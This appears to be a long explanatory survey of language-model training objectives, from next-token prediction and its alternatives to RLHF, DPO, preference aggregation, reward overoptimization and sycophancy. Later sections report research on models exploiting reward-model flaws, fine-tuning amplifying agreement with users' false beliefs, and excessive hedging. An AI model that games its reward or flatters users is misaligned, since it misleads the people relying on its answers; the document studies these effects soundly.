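A sound justification in 2018 would have had to start with the purpose, because the two objectives were good at different things. If the purpose was a single model that handles tasks described in ordinary words, the ability to write mattered more than a record score on GLUE. The justification would also have needed evidence that a lower loss serves that purpose, and a forecast of what more computation would bring. OpenAI had a little of the evidence, since GPT-1's scores on tasks without fine-tuning rose steadily during pretraining. A forecasting method existed too, because Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had reported in December 2017 that error falls predictably with more data in several fields, including language modelling.

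No one had yet stated what result would count against next-token prediction and then compared it with the alternatives for the same purpose, using the same amount of compute. The 2018 BERT paper did compare its model with a left-to-right version trained on the same data, which did worse, but it judged them by fine-tuning on labelled tasks. Wang and colleagues' comparison on tasks described in words came in 2022.

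## Objectives proposed in place of next-token prediction

Since 2024, researchers have compared next-token prediction with several alternatives under controlled conditions. If an alternative does better in a fair comparison, the success of GPT-3 and its successors is weaker evidence that next-token prediction was the best choice. The alternatives address different faults in next-token prediction, and most still use it somewhere in training.

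### A path-finding task that next-token training fails to teach

A common complaint about language models is that their small errors accumulate as they generate text. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) treat this as a fault in how the model generates text rather than in what it learns, since a program that checked each step and backtracked might still get a good answer from the same model. They looked for a task where the model never learns to predict the next token well.

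They suspected teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it learns to predict the next one. In their test task, several separate paths lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. For example, suppose one path leads from node 7 through 3 and 9 to 4, and another leads from 7 through 5 and 1 to 8:

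> 3→9, 1→8, 7→5, 9→4, 7→3, 5→1; start 7, goal 8

The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. A model that already has "7, 5" can predict the 1 just by finding the connection that begins with 5. It can predict the 8 the same way, from the connection that begins with 1. But two connections begin with 7, so it has to work backward from the goal to predict the 5, going from 8 to 1 to 5.

The model soon learns the lookup, which is enough to predict every node except the one after the start. From then on, it could learn to plan only from predicting that node. This takes several operations in a row, and a model that has learned all but one of them does no better than a model that has learned none, so the loss gives gradient descent little signal. With 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, a learner might have to search through 100,000 combinations.

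Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different architecture, on 200,000 such graphs until they fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, so they were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When given a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, which confirms that they had learned the lookup.

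The same architectures learned the task when the researchers reversed the answers, so each path ran from the goal back to the start. The two orders are equal under the compression argument for next-token prediction, but these networks, which learn by gradient descent, did no better than guessing when the path ran from start to goal.

Another remedy was to replace the correct answer in the model's input with uninformative tokens, which made the lookup impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, notes that the results were inconsistent but still counts them as evidence that teacher forcing is at fault.

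It is unclear how often ordinary text has this structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest fiction as an example, because a writer may have to work out a character's backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the text, but they did not test this. The failure also depends on the model answering immediately. If it wrote out the path backward before answering, every node would be easy to look up, so models trained to reason at length may avoid the problem.

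### Predicting further ahead

Multi-token prediction makes the lookup less useful by asking for more than one token at a time. The network has extra output layers, called heads, and each predicts a token further ahead from the same visible text. If the text so far ends at position t, the loss for two tokens is

> −log p(token t+1 | text up to t) − log p(token t+2 | text up to t).

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, so this objective adds to next-token prediction instead of replacing it. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on it. On multiple-choice tests, models trained to predict two tokens scored the same as those trained to predict one, and models trained to predict four scored slightly worse. Both the two-token and four-token models wrote somewhat better summaries,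 though the gains were usually less than one point on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

Predicting a few extra tokens may not reach the part of the text that matters. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a single extra head that predicts a summary of the later text. In the simple version, the head predicts which tokens will appear in the next stretch, regardless of order. In the learned version, the head learns to match how a second language model, trained beforehand to read from right to left, internally represents the text still to come.

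On the path-finding task with two paths, the simple summary led to perfect accuracy, while multi-token prediction failed on the longer paths even with four additional heads. Mahajan and colleagues then pretrained larger models, those with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens and those with 8 billion on a trillion. The table gives accuracy in percent on two sets of science questions (ARC), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and two of programming problems (MBPP and HumanEval+). A mathematics or programming problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

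| Size and objective | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, next-token | 26.3 | 26.3 | 41.0 | **21.3** | 52.1 | 30.1 |
| 3B, multi-token | 27.2 | 24.5 | 41.1 | 19.6 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| 3B, DeepSeek's multi-token | **29.3** | **27.4** | 41.7 | 20.1 | **53.7** | **34.8** |
| 3B, learned summary | 27.7 | 25.5 | **43.6** | 21.2 | 52.4 | 30.5 |
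| 8B, next-token | 71.8 | 53.1 | **71.6** | 34.2 | 65.7 | 47.8 |
| 8B, multi-token | 73.6 | 55.2 | 67.8 | 30.9 | 67.2 | **54.1** |
| 8B, DeepSeek's multi-token | 61.7 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 33.5 | 67.8 | 52.6 |
| 8B, learned summary | **76.6** | **55.9** | 70.5 | **35.1** | **68.3** | **54.1** |

At 8 billion parameters, the learned summary beat next-token prediction on five of the six tests, although the difference on MATH was within the margin of error. At 3 billion the results were mixed, and DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction did best on four tests. At the larger size, however, that version scored about 10 points below next-token prediction on both sets of science questions, so a team that used the small models to choose an objective for science questions would have chosen badly. The small models' science scores were a poor guide in any case, because guessing among four options gives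 25 percent.

All the models were trained on the same data, but the learned summary roughly doubles the computation needed for training because it requires a second, right-to-left model as large as the first. Mahajan and colleagues consider this reasonable now that text is scarcer than computing power. Their comparison does not show what next-token prediction would have achieved with twice the computation, for example in a larger model.

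The best distance to look ahead also depends on the task. With the simple summary, lengthening the window from 12 tokens to 100 raised the GSM8K score from 69.9 to 71.4 percent but lowered the ARC-Easy score from 73.7 to 66.2 percent.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models write by filling in blanks over several rounds. Their usual training procedure resembles BERT's masked prediction, except that the share of hidden text varies from almost none to all of it. For each passage, the procedure picks a rate r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, and the loss is

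> (1/r) × the sum of −log p(token) over the hidden tokens.

At a masking rate of 0.1, a passage of 1,000 tokens has about 100 hidden tokens, each with a weight of 10. At a rate of 0.5, it has about 500, each with a weight of 2, so the passage's total weight is about the same whatever the rate. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden, predicts them all, hides most of them again and repeats, keeping more each time.

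Diffusion models can generate text much faster by filling in many tokens at once, but they take more computation to train. Earlier studies found that when models see each text only once, diffusion needs up to 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when text is scarce and training repeats it, in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). They trained 100 models with each objective, on datasets of 25 million to 100 million unique tokens.

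After a single pass over 100 million tokens, next-token prediction had a much lower loss than diffusion, 7.07 against 10.65. After many passes, diffusion did better. Its best loss was 3.55, after 500 passes, while next-token prediction reached 3.71 after 50 and then got worse on new text as it memorized the training text. The computation diffusion needed to match next-token prediction grew roughly as the amount of text to the power 2.17, so ten times as much text would require about 150 times the computation.

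*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) reports a similar crossover in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At the smallest size, diffusion learned about as much from 0.5 billion unique tokens as next-token prediction did from 1.5 billion. With much more text than that, next-token prediction kept its lead throughout training. Ni and colleagues attribute diffusion's advantage partly to random masking, which turns each passage into many different training examples.

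Both teams used settings originally tuned for next-token models, but these suited training that sees each text once, so they did not necessarily give next-token models an advantage on repeated text. The settings included a weight decay of 0.1, a mild pull of the parameters toward zero that limits memorization. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found this too weak to stop next-token models from memorizing repeated text. Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six tests.

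| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.83 |
| Next-token prediction with randomly masked input | 47.98 |
| Diffusion | 48.08 |
| Next-token prediction with weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Next-token prediction with dropout | **51.30** |

Randomly masking the input gave next-token prediction almost all of diffusion's advantage. Two older remedies did better than diffusion, and the best was dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units during training.

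Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, strengthened the weight decay for both diffusion and next-token prediction. With the usual weight decay, they reproduced diffusion's lead, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for next-token prediction. With the stronger weight decay, diffusion reached 3.48 and next-token prediction 3.42. The two were about level, because the figure for diffusion is an upper bound on its true loss. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from a poorly tuned baseline, much as BERT's short training had distorted earlier comparisons. The test may still have been slightly unfair to diffusion, because Xu and colleagues chose the stronger setting by tuning next-token models.

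The two approaches can also be combined. Adding a next-token loss on randomly masked copies of the text lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. Across the larger data sets, the estimated benefit is equal to that of having 1.3 times as much text, although each training step requires a second pass through the network.

Speed is now the more practical argument for diffusion. Google's DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). Google converted it from Gemma 4, an ordinary next-token model, with less than 10 percent of the tokens used to train the original.

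*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, a system that keeps more of the original objective. One set of parameters is trained by next-token prediction and determines what the model writes, while a small additional set is trained to produce several of those tokens at once. Uno runs up to three times as fast as the model it is built on. An 8-billion-parameter version outperformed DiffusionGemma, which has about 25 billion parameters, on every test of coding, tool use and long documents that the developers tried.

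### Predicting representations

A model that predicts the missing part of a photograph pixel by pixel has to account for every blade of grass, although few uses of the model depend on such detail. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which instead predicts an abstract representation of the missing part.

Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains the parts. One encoder turns the visible part of an image, x, into a list of numbers, and another encoder does the same for the hidden part, y. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first, and training lowers the distance between the estimate and the actual list:

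> loss = distance between predictor(encoder(x)) and encoder(y).

If x shows the bonnet of a car and y shows the wheels, the prediction can succeed only when the first list records that this is a car. The exact pattern of dirt on the wheels is unpredictable, so the prediction is better if the second encoder leaves it out.

This loss can be zero even when the network has learned nothing, because both encoders can give the same list for every image and the predictor can give that list too. JEPA therefore needs an additional mechanism to prevent this collapse, such as requiring each number in the list to vary across images and to be uncorrelated with the others. Next-token prediction can't collapse in this way because its targets are tokens from the text, not outputs of the network.

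LeCun left Meta to found AMI, which builds "world models" of physical surroundings and has reportedly raised $1 billion. In July 2026 he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He considers language models useful but does not think they will lead to real intelligence.

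This argument is as much about data as about the loss, since a next-token model could also train on video. LeCun's objection to predicting raw details also applies less to text, which he regards as already highly compressed, as Litman notes. LeCun's general forecast is hard to test without a definition of real intelligence. Systems first trained on next-token prediction have produced new mathematics, which counts against the stronger versions of the forecast but is not evidence about handling physical objects, the ability LeCun emphasizes.

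### Matching text to images

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that separately trained JEPAs reach the same representation under a certain condition. Other researchers had observed that as language and vision models grow, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Two captions that are close together in a language model's representation tend to belong to images that are close together in a vision model's.

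Let z be a state of the world, such as a dog running on a beach, and let g(z) be an observation of it, either a photograph or a caption. Each JEPA trains on pairs of observations and learns to give the two members of a pair similar representations. The theorem states that for each medium m, the best possible encoder f satisfies

> fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z) for every state z,

where h is a single representation shared by all media and Qₘ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which leaves all distances unchanged. The proof is short. If every state has its own photograph and its own caption, training on captions is the same mathematical problem as training on photographs, with the inputs relabelled. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations, both encoders must reach it.

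The theorem requires a finite number of states, observations that each identify their state completely, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss on the whole distribution. The pairs in each medium must also connect the same states equally often. Real captions don't identify their state completely, since "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the solution is unique for one kind of JEPA, but not for the kind they used in their experiments. They also state that no experiment meets all the conditions exactly.

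The theory still makes the testable prediction that two captions written by different people for one photograph work better as a training pair than two altered copies of a single caption. The separately written captions share the scene but not the wording, while the altered copies share both, so an encoder trained on the copies may use part of its capacity to represent wording, which has no counterpart in the image. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has a similar mathematical form, with the text so far and the next token as the pair. Because both come from one document and share its style, Balestriero and LeCun expected next-token prediction to align less well with images, though they did not prove this.

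Alignment here is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a text model have in common, measured on 1,024 images with captions. Chance gives about 0.01. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples from pairs of different descriptions. A next-token model of the same size reached 0.111 after 900 million samples from the same collection, about 42 times as many.

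The factor of 42 is a ratio of samples. Each JEPA sample contains three texts, so the ratio of tokens is only 14. The researchers also did not score the next-token model at any earlier point, so it may have reached 0.111 sooner. In a comparison of smaller networks at equal numbers of samples, the scores were 0.108 and 0.071.

The JEPA also benefited from information about which texts described the same image. Two of the three texts came from an image-captioning program whose vision component had been trained on images paired with text. With only the original caption and a paraphrase written without access to the image, the JEPA's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. But the pairing information does not explain all of the JEPA's advantage. In a separate experiment on human-written captions, giving a next-token model both captions of an image raised its score only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the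 JEPA reached 0.062.

With 900 million samples, the JEPA's best score for alignment with vision models was 0.184, above the 0.154 of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with more than 600 times as many parameters. The score doesn't measure general ability. The JEPA outputs a list of numbers, so it can't answer a question or write a program as the Qwen model can. Even for captioning images, Balestriero and LeCun got their best results by attaching a separate language model to produce the words. The JEPA's objective may well be the better one for building an image search engine.

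### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning at the end of training, but several groups have proposed using it on ordinary text during pretraining, so that a model learns to reason before it predicts. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes its reasoning and then predicts the next token, earning a reward of 1 if the token matches the text and 0 otherwise. This is like reinforcement learning with checkable answers, except that any document can supply the answers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the idea from single tokens to longer segments.

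A strict match can penalize a sensible prediction. If a review continues "The acting was superb", a model that predicts "excellent" earns nothing. *RLP* (2025) uses a more gradual reward:

> reward = log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log p(next token | text).

The reward is about 0.69 if the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, and about −0.69 if it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2. The researchers used this objective in the last phase of pretraining. Its benefits remained after identical later training and were largest on tests that require a lot of reasoning, such as the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

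These methods depend on a model that has already learned to write useful reasoning in earlier training, and they have to generate many tokens to learn from one. Their target is also unchanged, since the reward still measures how well the model predicts existing text. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the ordinary next-token loss as a special case of a broader reward-based objective. It changes how that objective handles correct and incorrect tokens to study how diverse a model's outputs should be before reinforcement learning begins.

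### The defence of next-token prediction

Defenders of next-token prediction can point out that the largest models still rely on it. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, writes that modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time. He attributes their success at scale partly to efficiency, because every position in a text poses the same kind of task and a transformer can train on all positions in parallel. Balestriero and LeCun, who criticize next-token prediction, also describe it as the objective behind today's largest models.

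The alternatives have mostly been tested at a much smaller scale than next-token prediction. The path-finding experiments used models no larger than GPT-2, the text JEPA had 109 million parameters, and the pretraining comparisons of future summaries and diffusion used models of at most 8 billion. Larger systems that use an alternative have usually also trained on next-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 use multi-token prediction as an additional loss, and DiffusionGemma began as a next-token model.

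A model trained with a next-token loss can also encode information about later tokens. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary language models already contain a lot of this information, and that small additions to the network can make it usable without harming normal generation. This weakens the general complaint that such models cannot plan, but it does not remove the path-finding failure.

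The widespread use of next-token prediction is limited evidence that it is better, because developers have adapted much of their other work to it. Small experiments are also limited evidence for its rivals. Diffusion lost most of its advantage on repeated text once researchers tuned the baseline, and DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction fell from first to last on the science questions when the models grew. The results so far count against the claim that next-token prediction is best for every purpose, but none of these studies compares it with a complete, separately tuned replacement at the scale of the largest models.

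## Learning the objective from human preferences

Pretraining objectives measure how well a model predicts existing data. Chatbot developers want helpful answers, and nobody knows how to write "helpful" as a formula. But people can read two answers and pick the better one, and preference-based fine-tuning turns many such choices into a reward. Developers no longer have to write the reward by hand, but they have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the replies.

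*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. The robot needs a reward that a program can calculate from its sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. Training the robot on demonstrations doesn't work when people can't perform the task, for example because the robot's body is nothing like a human one, but they can still recognize good behaviour.

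"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" asked people to compare short video clips rather than score them, because their comparisons were more consistent. In simulated robotics tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict scores. In Atari games, neither was reliably better.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

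> the probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Chess ratings work much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The reward model is typically a language model altered to output a single number. For each comparison, its loss is

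> −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

This is the same logarithmic loss as in next-token prediction, applied to the rater's choice instead of the next token.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise the average of

> r(answer) − β ln(π(answer)/ρ(answer)),

where π is the answer's probability under the model in training and ρ is its probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the drift that the penalty limits.

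The penalty is there partly because the reward model learned from comparisons between answers typical of the starting model, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, since raters had been asked to judge only style. Without the penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

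### What the model learns from a 60–40 split

Suppose 60 percent of raters mildly prefer answer A and 40 percent strongly prefer answer B. If g is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

> −0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln σ(−g).

The slope of the loss is σ(g) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6. This gives g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour.

This calculation leaves out how strongly each rater prefers A or B. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to each of the 60 percent, and B is worth 5 points more than A to each of the 40 percent. On average B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 points, but the reward model still scores A 0.41 higher, just as it would if everyone's preference were mild. Asking more raters would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely.

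When people are inconsistent, their comparisons carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if this random variation is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the learned scores rank the answers by their average value to people. The ranking can differ from average value when the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

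Fine-tuning can then turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible solution to the penalized objective:

> π(answer) is proportional to ρ(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β).

If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, this solution makes A 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as B. With β = 1, the model gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. With β = 0.1, A is 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely as B, so the model gives A 98 percent of the time.

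### Training without a reward model

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to remove the separate reward model, in a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

> r(answer) = β ln(π(answer)/ρ(answer)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

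> −ln σ(β ln(π(preferred)/ρ(preferred)) − β ln(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected))).

Designers can therefore train directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. This simplifies training, but DPO combines people's preferences in the same way. In the 60–40 example, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, its loss is also lowest when A is 58 times as likely as B.

### Adding up different people's preferences

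Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the more rivals it beats on each ballot. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison.

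This is because, when the loss is at its minimum, the reward model predicts the same total number of wins for each answer against its rivals as the answer actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the order of the scores matches the order of the wins.

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows the percentage of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

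| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | **70** |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

The reward model scores B about 0.31 above A, although most raters prefer A to B. If the designer leaves C out, the model again scores A 0.41 above B. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the designer includes.

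Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 60 percent pretended to rank B last, the averages would be 60 for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and their favourite would win. Social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count has this weakness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

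They also prove that even unlimited comparisons don't contain enough information to recover average values in every case, so no improvement to the algorithm can fully solve this problem. The average isn't always the right target either. They point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Designers who choose to learn from preferences are therefore also choosing a voting rule, whether or not they think of it that way.

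### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues had good evidence that the method could work, but only in games and simulations. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

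They also found that the timing of the feedback mattered. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play, so it captured only part of the true reward.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time. Summarization was harder, and even after training on 60,000 human judgments, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles.

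The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying kept the summaries truthful. The researchers counted 29 of 30 news summaries as accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But the researchers acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the raters had judged.

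A programming error showed how much the objective matters. It reversed the sign of the reward, but it also changed the drift penalty in a way that kept the model writing natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The episode clearly illustrates premise 2, since reversing the sign produced fluent text of the kind that raters were supposed to reject.

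Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI developed InstructGPT, the method's best-known early success, and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called next-token prediction "misaligned" because predicting a web page differs from following a user's instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

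Raters preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They also preferred it 73 percent of the time to a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so training on preferences improved the answers further. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

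This was a better test than anyone had given next-token prediction in 2018, because it compared the new objective with alternatives for the same purpose. But the main measure of success was raters' preference, which the training had also optimized. Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who trained it, because such a test can't show whether their judgments capture what people really care about.

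Ouyang and colleagues hired new raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose data they had been trained on. These results make it unlikely that the models had learned only a few individuals' quirks. However, the tests could not detect a weakness that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, and the new raters came from the same staffing companies as the original ones.

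Other measurements were mostly encouraging. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which raters had preferred to a GPT-3 more than 100 times as large, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on a test of truthfulness.

InstructGPT also hedged a lot, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, for example, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers wrote that the model reflected the preferences of particular contractors, researchers and customers, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

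OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, in November 2022. By April 2025 about 500 million people were using it every week, according to an OpenAI statement preserved by Longterm Wiki. Its success helped make preference-based fine-tuning standard. But popularity is another measure of what users like. ChatGPT also had a strong underlying model and a free, simple interface, and OpenAI did not release the same product without the preference stage, so nobody can say how much that stage contributed to its success.

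### How too much optimization lowers quality

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters' judgment, and a language model can find answers that score well because of the imperfections. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human raters would have required too many ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model's answers against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold one.

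In one method, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

> best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the square of d is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the curve's shape for the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

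| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | **1.00** |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watched only that score would see steady improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is strong evidence that the formula does not merely fit the data used to choose it.

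The fall in the gold score is an example of Goodhart's law, and ordinary measurement noise doesn't explain it. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting answers that the small model scores highly would still raise the gold score, though more slowly than expected. A decline means that heavy optimization finds answers the small model misjudges in a more systematic way.

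Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

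DPO does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge answers and found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the designer allows. The largest achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

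> the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the improvement by only about 41 percent when the model has enough room to drift. The formula also suggests that designers should let K grow in step with ln M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified problem in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results.

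The gold model counts as correct by definition, so all these curves show how optimization pulls a reward model away from its raters, but not how far the raters' judgments are from the designers' purpose.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy shows how an error in the raters' judgment can spread to the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user states a false belief. If the reward model scores answers that agree with the user higher than answers that correct them, fine-tuning makes agreement more common.

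Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and agreeing raises the reward by exactly 1. According to the formula for the best solution, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(1/β). The rate of agreement rises to 65 percent with β = 0.5 and to 93 percent with β = 0.25.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or objection. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

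Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Sharma and colleagues, in a study cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

Some sycophancy, though, evidently comes from pretraining rather than preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted toward B. They also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong.

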